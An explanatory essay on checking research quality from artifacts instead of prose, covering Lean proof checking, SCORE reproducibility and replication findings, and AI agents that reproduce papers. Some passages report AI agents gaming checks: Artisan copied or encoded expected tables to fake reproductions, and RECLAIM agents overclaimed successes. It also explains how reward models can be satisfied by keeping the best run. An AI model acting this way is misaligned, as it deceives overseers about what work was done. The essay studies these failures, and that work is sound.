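# Which aspects of research quality can be checked without reading the narrative

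## Research quality, the narrative and the artifacts

Research quality is the extent to which a piece of research is sound, new and worth having. These properties are separate. A study can be free of error and still repeat something that specialists have known for thirty years, or it can report an important new effect that disappears when another laboratory collects fresh data. Referees and readers mostly judge these properties by reading the paper, which means following the authors' account of what they asked, did and found. But a study usually also produces data, code, log files or a formal proof, which a checker can examine without following that account. Computational scientists have long asked how much such checks can settle, and the question has become pressing since AI systems began to write papers in volume.

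### The dimensions of quality

Correctness covers three things that can fail separately. One is that the printed numbers are the ones the described analysis produces from the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* that sceptical readers ask whether the design justifies the conclusion and whether the measures are valid, but ordinarily assume that the analyses and outcomes were reported precisely.

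Correctness also requires a design that supports the inference. The glossary of repliCATS (2021), a University of Melbourne project that collects expert judgments on claims in the social and behavioural sciences, calls this design validity. Its example is that a correlation cannot show causation, however careful the arithmetic. The glossary separately lists analytic validity, which means that the statistical inferences and their assumptions suit the hypothesis and the data. The two belong together for most purposes, since both concern whether a procedure, followed perfectly, could support the inference.

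Finally, the conclusion has to stay within the evidence. If researchers test a drug on forty young men and then recommend it for everyone, their paper is wrong even if the trial was well designed and the calculations were correct.

Three further dimensions concern what happens when somebody repeats the work. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses, and replicability means getting a similar result for the same question with new data. These definitions come from the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The Center settled on them for SCORE, a programme that repeated social-science studies in all three ways. It had itself added to the confusion over these terms, because some of its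 earlier "reproducibility projects" collected new data and so tested what it now calls replicability. Success in one dimension does not guarantee success in another. If the analysis code has a bug, for example, everyone who reruns the code will reproduce the bug. The Center also warns that "credible" does not mean "true", since a well-run study can still be wrong.

Unlike all of these, novelty and significance depend on things outside the study. A result is novel if nobody has published it before, so a theorem can stop being novel if someone else publishes it first. It is significant if it affects practice or other researchers' work, and part of that effect lies in the future. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, uses a slightly different list of properties: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. Impact is close to significance. Provenance, the traceable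 origin of each result, is better regarded as a feature of a study's records than as a merit of its findings, though it makes several of the other properties easier to check.

### The paper as a record of the work

The narrative of a study is the prose of the paper or report, in which the authors explain the question, the method, the results and what they mean. An artifact is anything else the study leaves behind, such as code, data, configuration files, logs or a formal proof. An execution trace is an artifact that records what somebody ran, in order, with inputs and outputs, including the attempts they abandoned.

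Scientists complained about the narrative as a record long before anyone could publish a trace. In a BBC talk titled *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is. He objected to the standard format, not to the accuracy of his colleagues' facts or conclusions. In that format, authors present their results as if they had gathered facts without any expectations, and wait until the discussion to pretend to consider whether the facts mean anything. Medawar argued that real experimenters start with an expectation, which governs which observations they treat as relevant and which experiments they do. He concluded that the paper gives a "totally misleading narrative of the processes of thought" behind the discovery.

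If Medawar was right, the narrative is a poor guide to the order of events, which is relevant to research quality. The repliCATS glossary lists presenting an ad hoc finding as a prediction among questionable research practices. A dated execution trace can expose this practice, at least where the prediction was recorded in the files. Medawar's own remedy, however, was a more honest narrative, with the discussion at the front.

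The other early complaint came from people who worked with computers, and it led to a different remedy. Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, ran a group that made images of the earth's interior from seismic data. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) describes papers in which a button in a figure's caption recalculated the figure from its data, parameters and programs. To test such a document, a person deletes all the figures marked as reproducible, checks that none remain, rebuilds them, and checks whether the originals have come back. Claerbout and Karrenbach wrote that judging reproducibility in this sense no longer took an expert and that "a clerk can do it". In their group's latest progress report at the time, somewhat more than half of 246 illustrations were reproducible.

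The clerk is an early example of a checker who learns something about a study without reading it. The clerk learns only a little, though, because a reproduced figure can match the original exactly and still plot the wrong quantity.

Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, turned Claerbout's practice into a slogan. An article about computational science, they wrote, "is merely advertising of the scholarship"; the scholarship itself is the complete software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. They worked on wavelets, which are mathematical tools for analysing signals, and their evidence was a set of embarrassing stories. In one, a composite of two true incidents, a reader asks an author which parameters produced a striking published picture. The author has forgotten them, and had decided to leave the details vague after attempts to reconstruct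 the figure gave only ugly results.

Another story shows more clearly why prose is not enough. A student keeps telling a professor that the professor's idea does not work. The idea may be wrong, or the student may have implemented it incorrectly, chosen bad parameters for a good implementation, or displayed the wrong aspect of good output. Talking cannot establish which, so the professor has to examine the student's computing environment. For this reason, Buckheit and Donoho released their own computing environment, a package of more than 700 files with the code for the figures in their group's articles.

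The slogan goes too far in one respect, because a directory of scripts contains no assertion. Someone who runs every script and reproduces every figure still does not know what the figures are meant to establish. Similarly, the professor cannot decide whether the student displayed "the wrong aspect" without knowing what the problem was. Both need some statement of what the study asserts, though it need not be a whole paper.

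### Three grades of not reading

"Without reading the narrative" can mean at least three things. The strictest is text-free checking, in which the checker has the artifacts but no prose. The second is mechanical extraction, in which a program pulls numbers, table entries and references from the paper and compares them with the artifacts or a database, but nobody follows the argument. The loosest is claim-only reading, in which the checker reads a claim statement, which is a short, structured statement of what the study asserts, without argument or framing.

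A hypothetical study illustrates the differences. A team proposes a new way to train an image classifier and reports that it raises accuracy on a 1,000-image test set from 81% to 84%. The team releases the code, data, settings and execution trace. In the discussion section, it recommends that hospitals use the method to read X-rays.

A checker that doesn't read the narrative can rerun the code and compare the outputs with the stored logs. It can also search for test images that occur in the training set, which would let the classifier score by memory. Suppose it also finds ten training runs of the new method in the trace, with accuracies from 80% to 84%, and a single run of the old method at 81%. It can't tell from the files whether the reported figure is wrong, because that depends on what the team claimed. If the team reported 84% as the best of ten runs, the number is right but the comparison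 is unfair, whereas if the team reported it as the method's average, the number is false.

Mechanical extraction catches a different class of fault. A program can take "84%" and "1,000" from the results table, calculate that the file of saved predictions should contain 840 correct answers, and count them. It can also look up every reference and flag any that does not exist. These checks catch typing errors and figures left over from an older run. They miss the best-of-ten problem unless a table label reveals it, and they miss real references that don't support the sentences that cite them.

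Now give the checker one claim statement: "With equal effort spent on both, the new method averages 84% over ten runs, against 81% for the old." The trace contradicts it twice, on the average and on the equal effort. One sentence has turned a suspicious pattern into a definite finding. The other questions about the study need varying amounts of text:

| Question about the study | Least text the checker needs | How the check goes |
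|---|---|---|
| Did the team do the computation as stated? | Mechanical extraction for the numbers; the method section for the procedure | Count correct predictions; compare the code with the described steps |
| Does the design support the inference? | None for some faults, a claim statement for others | Look for shared images; compare the effort spent on each method |
| Does the conclusion stay within the evidence? | The narrative, wherever it goes beyond the claim statement | Find the advice to hospitals and ask what supports it |
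| Is the result reproducible? | None against the logs; extraction against the paper | Rerun the code |
| Is it robust? | A claim statement | Vary reasonable choices and see whether the advantage persists |
| Is it replicable? | A claim statement | Collect new images of the same kind and test both methods |
| Is it novel? | A claim statement that describes the method | Search earlier work for the same method or result |
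| Is it significant? | A claim statement, plus knowledge of the field | Ask who would act differently because of three points |

A check of method-code alignment tests whether the code carries out the steps described in the method section. It is hard to classify because a person or program must read at least that part of the paper.

Claim-only reading also has a weakness, because it relies on whoever writes the claim statement. The repliCATS glossary defines a research claim as a single major finding with the methods and results behind it, distinct from the article, and notes that the claim in an abstract sometimes doesn't match the one the researchers tested. In the invented study, if the claim statement omits the advice to hospitals, the checker won't see the worst overreach. Claim manifests, which are machine-readable lists of a study's claims, have the same problem.

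### Why machine-written research makes the question pressing

People have limited time to read papers, and the supply of papers no longer depends on how fast people can write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. It names AI tools as one cause and announces a limit on how much each person may submit. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in machine learning. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of these papers in about three weeks, but 26 papers received none. The system kept the proposals, code, logs and results behind its papers, so a checker can examine more than the prose.

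Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report a similar experience in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, using ordinary subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month. Within a few weeks, their AI agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimization theory and physical science, 14 of which exist only as notes. They estimate that a full review would take them months. They also estimate, roughly, that turning results into papers took more computation than obtaining them. They point out that a result can be correct without motivation, related-work narrative or exposition, but they find it harder to judge whether a result is an important advance.

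Good prose has become a worse guide to research quality. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites evidence that more sophisticated writing goes with lower publication success among manuscripts written with AI help, the reverse of the pattern among human-written ones. Achim also presents an economic model of peer review in which editors cannot observe quality directly and must infer it from features that take effort to produce. Once those features become easy enough to produce, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors respond as well as they can. If editors could observe quality directly, the same change would never reduce verified knowledge. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives a reason to care about checks on artifacts, which make some parts of quality observable. Such checks are possible only when the artifacts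 are available. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The same checks matter for how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. With a verifiable reward, a program or proof checker computes that number and no one judges the text. The program may run tests on a piece of code or compare an answer with a known one. Ding and colleagues regard formal theorem proving as the purest case, because a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, gives a deterministic verdict. The usual alternative is a rubric judge, a language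 model that scores the work against a written list of criteria, but a model in training can learn to raise its score with persuasive prose. A verifiable reward prevents this, but the model learns to satisfy whatever the program measures, even where the program fails to check something important. If the reward in the invented study had been "accuracy above 81% on the test set", a model could have earned it by training ten times and keeping the best run, or by training on the test images.

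## Proofs checked by a computer

Mathematics has the strongest check of correctness that doesn't require reading the narrative. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant accepts or rejects the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

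### How Lean reaches a verdict

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and take most of their definitions from mathlib, a shared library of over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

In Lean, every statement is a type, in roughly the sense that programmers give the word, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that every prime greater than 2 is odd is a function. It takes a number n, a proof that n is prime, and a proof that n is greater than 2, and it returns a proof that n is odd. To prove that 7 is odd, a user applies this function to 7, a proof that 7 is prime, and a proof that 7 is greater than 2. If the user mistakenly supplies a proof that 5 is prime, the types don't match and Lean rejects the proof. A long proof consists of many such steps, nested inside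 one another.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every proof. Other software, including AI, may help build a proof, but nobody has to trust that software because the kernel checks the finished proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that it establishes its statement. Names and explanatory prose don't affect the result, so a theorem named "RiemannHypothesis" could state that 2 = 2.

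The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a false statement through. One protection is to check the same proof with kernels written by different people. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites verification files by Andrew Sutherland of MIT in which six kernels accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Large proofs also need powerful computers. The blogger at Xena ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

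### Gaps and axioms

A Lean file can compile and still leave the theorem unproved. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so mathematicians can derive results from a conjecture before anyone has proved it. A user can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone who adds the desired theorem as an axiom can "prove" it in one line.

Both tricks are easy to detect. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and the list includes any "sorry". Most finished proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, under these axioms, two statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and related objects become equal when grouped together. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a particle physics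 paper, reports exactly these three for its main results.

That list leaves out the theorem's own hypotheses. If a statement begins "suppose that the function is smooth", smoothness is part of the theorem, and the kernel will accept a valid proof even if the original paper never assumed it. Someone checking the proof can guard against some such changes with Lean's comparator tool, which the package index Reservoir describes. One file contains the target theorem, another contains the solution, and the settings list the permitted axioms. The tool confirms that the solution proves the target and not an easier variant, but a person still has to state the target correctly.

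### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

A number is perfect if its proper divisors, meaning all its divisors except itself, add up to the number. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose an AI system formalizes the claim that none is:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

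def NoOddPerfect : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 1 → Odd n → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

This definition is wrong, though it looks right, because "divisors" in mathlib includes the number itself. It should have used "properDivisors". Every number n greater than 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n, and these alone add up to n + 1. So no number above 1, odd or even, is "perfect" in this sense, which makes the theorem trivial. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it, but the theorem is unrelated to the old question.

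An error in formalizing a theorem is less dangerous if it makes the statement false than if it makes it easier to prove. A false statement comes to light when someone tries to prove it, whereas the computer will accept a correct proof of the easier one, which looks like success. The Xena post gives an example of the first kind, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets the variables be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample, and the kernel will never accept a proof.

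Testing the definition on a known case can reveal the second kind of error. Under the wrong definition, 6 is not perfect, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, so an attempt to prove that 6 is perfect would fail. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a definition is right, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

That can be a lot of reading for advanced mathematics. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib, according to a Xena post. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43.1-million-line proof of the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement. When the Xena post appeared, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the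 hardest of these definitions carefully.

The post argues that the best evidence for those definitions is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, because if the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from it and the theorem would be false. But a successful proof wouldn't rule out a definition so loose that it covered every group.

### How often the statements differ

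In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that translates whole research papers into Lean, and ran it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. One agent writes each formal statement, another compares its meaning with the original, and a third repairs any mismatch. Other agents then write the proofs. All 20 projects compiled without a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

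Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 mismatches were in seven papers, and in the worst only 18 of 24 items were faithful. The experts allowed the system to restore an assumption that the paper makes elsewhere, but not to add an unsupported assumption that narrows the claim, even if the proof needed it. In one unacceptable case, the system had assumed key facts that it should have derived.

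The 4.3% mismatch rate counts only errors that remained after an AI checker had approved the statements, and about a third of the papers contained at least one. The papers came from a single field, for which Bai and colleagues had prepared a library of background results, so the rate may be higher elsewhere. *Paper2Lean* gives no reason to think the rate is typical, and *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes the general rate among formalizations that compile as an open question.

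A more basic mismatch arises when the code covers only part of a paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the Lean file next to the paper could have wrongly assumed that the kernel had checked its proof.

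Standard test problems for AI provers have faults. *Discover and Prove* (2026) identifies three that recur: the formal statement gives away the answer, requires less than the original problem, or adds premises that a human contestant would not have. Its researchers checked the statements by hand because they considered current automatic comparisons unable to guarantee that the formal and original versions match. The informal statement can also be faulty, and if it is false, an accurate translation of it will be false too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from university textbooks and flags 18 as false as written or missing context after extraction.

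The most careful audits combine machine checks with reading. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such an audit for a theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a major result in quantum computing theory. The team checked the axioms automatically and compared the theorem with a separate target. Then the team and an author of the original paper read the theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives. They looked for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses, and didn't need to read the proof.

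### The proof in the paper

Even when the formal statement is right, the kernel checks only the formal proof, not the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the mistake, and Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of a true theorem, although the original argument was still wrong.

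Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler gap in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they don't claim that the written lemma is false. But another mathematician who uses that lemma can't rely on Lean's kernel having checked it.

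Formalization can also expose mistakes in written proofs, if the people or agents doing it follow the original argument and report where they had to depart from it. Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems behind the classification and had to use a different argument.

### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long used it, but nobody had proved that it "exists", meaning that it is mathematically well defined. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* is the official description of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a Millennium Prize. The prize also requires proving a "mass gap", roughly a minimum energy for the theory's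 particles, which OpenAI's theorem doesn't do.

OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe. The kernel had already settled whether the formal theorem followed from its definitions and axioms. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

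There was little to compare the definitions with. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture given that autumn, recommends a Lean library for physics but jokes that its definition of a quantum field theory is still "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or definition.

The reading found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues reported this on 25 November, writing that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Their statement doesn't describe the gap, but one could have arisen if the theorem said only that some quantum field theory satisfies certain general axioms. A much simpler theory, in which particles never interact, might be enough to prove that. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. These tests served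 the same purpose as asking whether 6 is perfect, but it took specialists to think of them. Once the specialists had written the tests in Lean, the kernel could check that the submission passed.

The committee accepted the proof but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. No kernel could have detected this, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether earlier work is credited.

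The split between validity and meaning also affected when the public saw the proof. The committee held the material back during its review, which caused considerable controversy. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to publish the Lean version first and the 1,147 pages of written proof later. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay because they thought readers should get such a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they also thought the physics community, not the committee, should set such a policy, so on 25 November they released all the remaining OpenAI material, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the known problems.

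## Repeating a study with the same data, other analyses and new data

The claims in most studies depend on data and on calculations made from the data, not on a theorem that a kernel could check. A checker who doesn't want to rely on the authors' account therefore has to repeat part of the work and compare the results. How much a match proves depends on which parts the checker keeps the same.

The largest body of evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that repeated social-science studies in three ways. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

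### The same data and the same analysis

A reproduction starts from the original data and, if the authors released it, the original code. The analyst runs the code, or writes new code from the paper's description, and compares the output with the printed statistics, such as the sample size, the effect size and the p-value. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05.)

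Miske and colleagues, who ran this part of SCORE, rated a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the published value, or within 0.05 for p-values. This tolerance is fairly generous. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.40 with a p-value of 0.03, and the rerun gives 0.35 and 0.06, the coefficient is 12.5% lower and the p-value has moved by 0.03. The claim therefore counts as approximately reproduced, even though the second result isn't statistically significant.

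For most papers the check could not begin. The team looked for the data behind 600 papers, online or by asking the authors, and got it for only 24%. Fields differed a great deal: the rate was 54% in political science and 3% in education. In the end the analysts tested 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the dataset from public sources such as census records. Of these, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. The rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

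| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data, but no code | 73% | 43% |
| Only public source data | 38% | 11% |

The middle row is based on about 22 papers and comes from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues. The manuscript's other percentages are within about three points of the published ones.

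A failure in the bottom row is hard to interpret. The published numbers may be wrong, or the analyst may have prepared the data differently because the paper didn't describe every step. When the authors have shared both data and code, there are fewer explanations that don't involve an error, yet about one paper in eleven still failed. A pass shows that this analysis of this data produces the published numbers, but not that the analysis was a good one.

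Newer papers may be more reproducible. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, reports that the economist Abel Brodeur found 85% computational reproducibility among economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023. Saunders contrasts this with SCORE's 54%. Part of the gap must come from the choice of fields, because economics and political science papers were also more reproducible than those from other fields in SCORE.

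### The same data and other analyses

In a robustness check, other analysts use the same data to answer the same question, but they choose how to analyze it. In a study of schooling and income, for example, one analyst might leave out retired people, another might adjust for the parents' income, and a third might do neither. All of these choices are defensible, and the original authors happened to make one of them.

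In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each study's data to at least five analysts, who worked independently. Other researchers then judged whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate. The team compared the results using Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. But in 74% of the reanalyses, analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

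The 34% and the 74% are compatible. If the original effect was 0.30 and a reanalysis gives 0.36, the new estimate falls outside the narrow range, but both analysts would say that the effect exists. Someone who only wants to know whether schooling raises income can rely on the 74%, but a government deciding whether a school programme is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect and should worry about the 34%.

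When a claim holds up under other analyses, the finding doesn't depend on one team's choices. The result of the check still depends on which analyses the checkers allow. Any finding would look fragile if they used foolish analyses, or solid if they used nearly identical ones. So besides a statement of the claim, the checkers need to know which analyses count as reasonable in the field.

### New data

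A replication addresses the same question with new data, which the checkers either collect themselves or take from an existing source that the original study didn't use. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted this for 274 claims from 164 papers. Their main test was whether the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the old one. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated. About 10% gave a significant result with an opposing pattern, and the rest showed no significant effect.

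Small samples don't explain most of the failures. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. But the effects were usually smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation in the outcome to about 1%. Some decline is to be expected, because the team chose only positive results to replicate, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to report positive results.

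The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. Under the strictest, a replication succeeds only if the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values that the new data supports. A replication can therefore fail by finding a larger effect than the original did. Under the most lenient, a replication succeeds if the old and new data together support the claim. This favours success, since the old data already supported the claim.

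Researchers must decide what counts as the same study before they choose a definition of success. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or leaders in general. If the replication fails, the original authors can reasonably reply that it tested a different claim. A successful replication is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of the analysis on the original data, because a fluke in those data can't produce it, but people must first agree on what the original claim was.

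### Whether a cheap check can replace an expensive one

The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and colleagues combined evidence from across the SCORE programme and found only weak relations between the different measures of repeatability and credibility. This suggests that rerunning a paper's code, which costs much less than recruiting new participants, is not a reliable way to predict whether its findings will replicate with new data.

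This makes sense, since a team can keep perfect records of a result that arose by chance, or misprint a table about a real effect. The three pass rates come from studies that used different samples of papers, and the robustness figure counts reanalyses, so the rates shouldn't be read as successive stages that a paper goes through.

Forecasting is another possible shortcut. SCORE tested two ways of having people predict which findings would replicate. The repliCATS project held structured group discussions of the claims, and Replication Markets ran prediction markets on them. By their best-performing metrics, the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. About half of the papers replicated, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

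Three automated methods, including a prediction market populated by bots, did worse. None consistently predicted which claims would replicate. They belong to a programme that began in 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about what current language models could do.

Even the human forecasts can't replace a replication, because a forecaster who is right three times out of four doesn't know which forecasts are wrong. The forecasts are more useful for deciding which claims to test first.

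### Reruns that compute nothing

A program can check reproduction by running the code and comparing the numbers, which seems easier to automate than the other two checks. However, a match doesn't prove that the code calculated the number. Research artifacts often include the finished results, so a script can match the paper by printing a stored table. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that only wrote plausible code and one that reproduced a number can leave the same final repository. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each agent ran.

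Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, studied this problem with Artisan, an AI agent that writes scripts to regenerate the tables in software engineering papers. They sort the scripts that produce the right numbers into three groups:

- A copied-results script takes the numbers from the paper or from a stored results file.
- A last-mile script starts from stored raw data and repeats only the final analysis.
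- A full reproduction also generates the raw data again.

Baek and Pradel accept last-mile scripts because some of the experiments would take hundreds of hours to repeat. That is a reasonable compromise, but these scripts don't check how the saved data were produced. Suppose a team runs a program 10,000 times, saves the running times and reports the average. A last-mile script checks that the team averaged the saved times correctly. It will still produce the published average if somebody invented the times or measured them on the wrong program.

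It was hard to stop agents from copying. Baek and Pradel first told their agent not to write the expected table into its script, so it stored the table in an encoded form and decoded it when the script ran. They then replaced the digits in the table with question marks, but the copying continued. Of the 30 scripts with copied results that they examined, 12 used stored results, 7 extracted the table from the paper's PDF and 7 took it from the saved output of notebooks. In three others the agent worked out the numbers from the surrounding text, and in one it found the preprint online and downloaded it.

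They had a second language model read each script and reject it if it only copied results. This judge reduced the number of copies among the 60 final scripts from 21 to 2. With the judge, Artisan succeeded on 44 of the 60 tables, 24 by full reproduction and 20 by a last-mile script. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted 3 of 30 copied-results scripts, and it rejected one genuine reproduction because it couldn't run the script and wrongly treated the output file as one that had been there all along.

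The honest reruns helped to reveal 20 mismatches between paper and artifact, in 13 of the 23 papers. Conference reviewers had already examined all 13 artifacts and given them a badge for being reusable. Most of the mismatches were small, but in one table an author's copying error had made a number too large by more than 285,000 orders of magnitude.

### What AI agents can reproduce

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from published papers in computer science, medicine and social science. In the hardest version, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. On the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, no model released before May 2025 scored above 38%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, scored 78% with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but no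 more than 42% with other agent software. After people corrected some grading errors, its score with Claude Code rose to 95.5%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined the logs of the best agents and found faults in the benchmark itself. Of its 45 tasks, 15 had errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a question no one could solve. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could find the answer in a file already there. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose these faults.

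Scores remained high after Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and the next four scored 97.4%. The top agents also scored close to the maximum on 19 tasks drawn mostly from other disciplines, including physics and engineering. Such results don't seem to come from memory of the published papers, since *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely recognised a paper from its anonymised code and data.

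Agents also save people time. In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Sessions with an agent took about half as long as those without one, and in 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after setup.

CORE-Bench is a favourable test, however, because its designers included only papers whose code they knew would run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025 by what their authors had released. The researchers chose one central result from each paper in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular test set, and set a tolerance for reproducing it. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when it had the code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code.

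Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents would probably do better than the ones they tested. Every agent they tested did worst when there was no code, which agrees with what SCORE found for human analysts.

RECLAIM gives no credit for an agent's own claim of success. Another language model, the auditor, traces each number back to the run that produced it, and a copied number scores zero. Copying was the main fault in only 9 of the 400 attempts, but the agents' accounts were still unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, while the strongest agent claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27.

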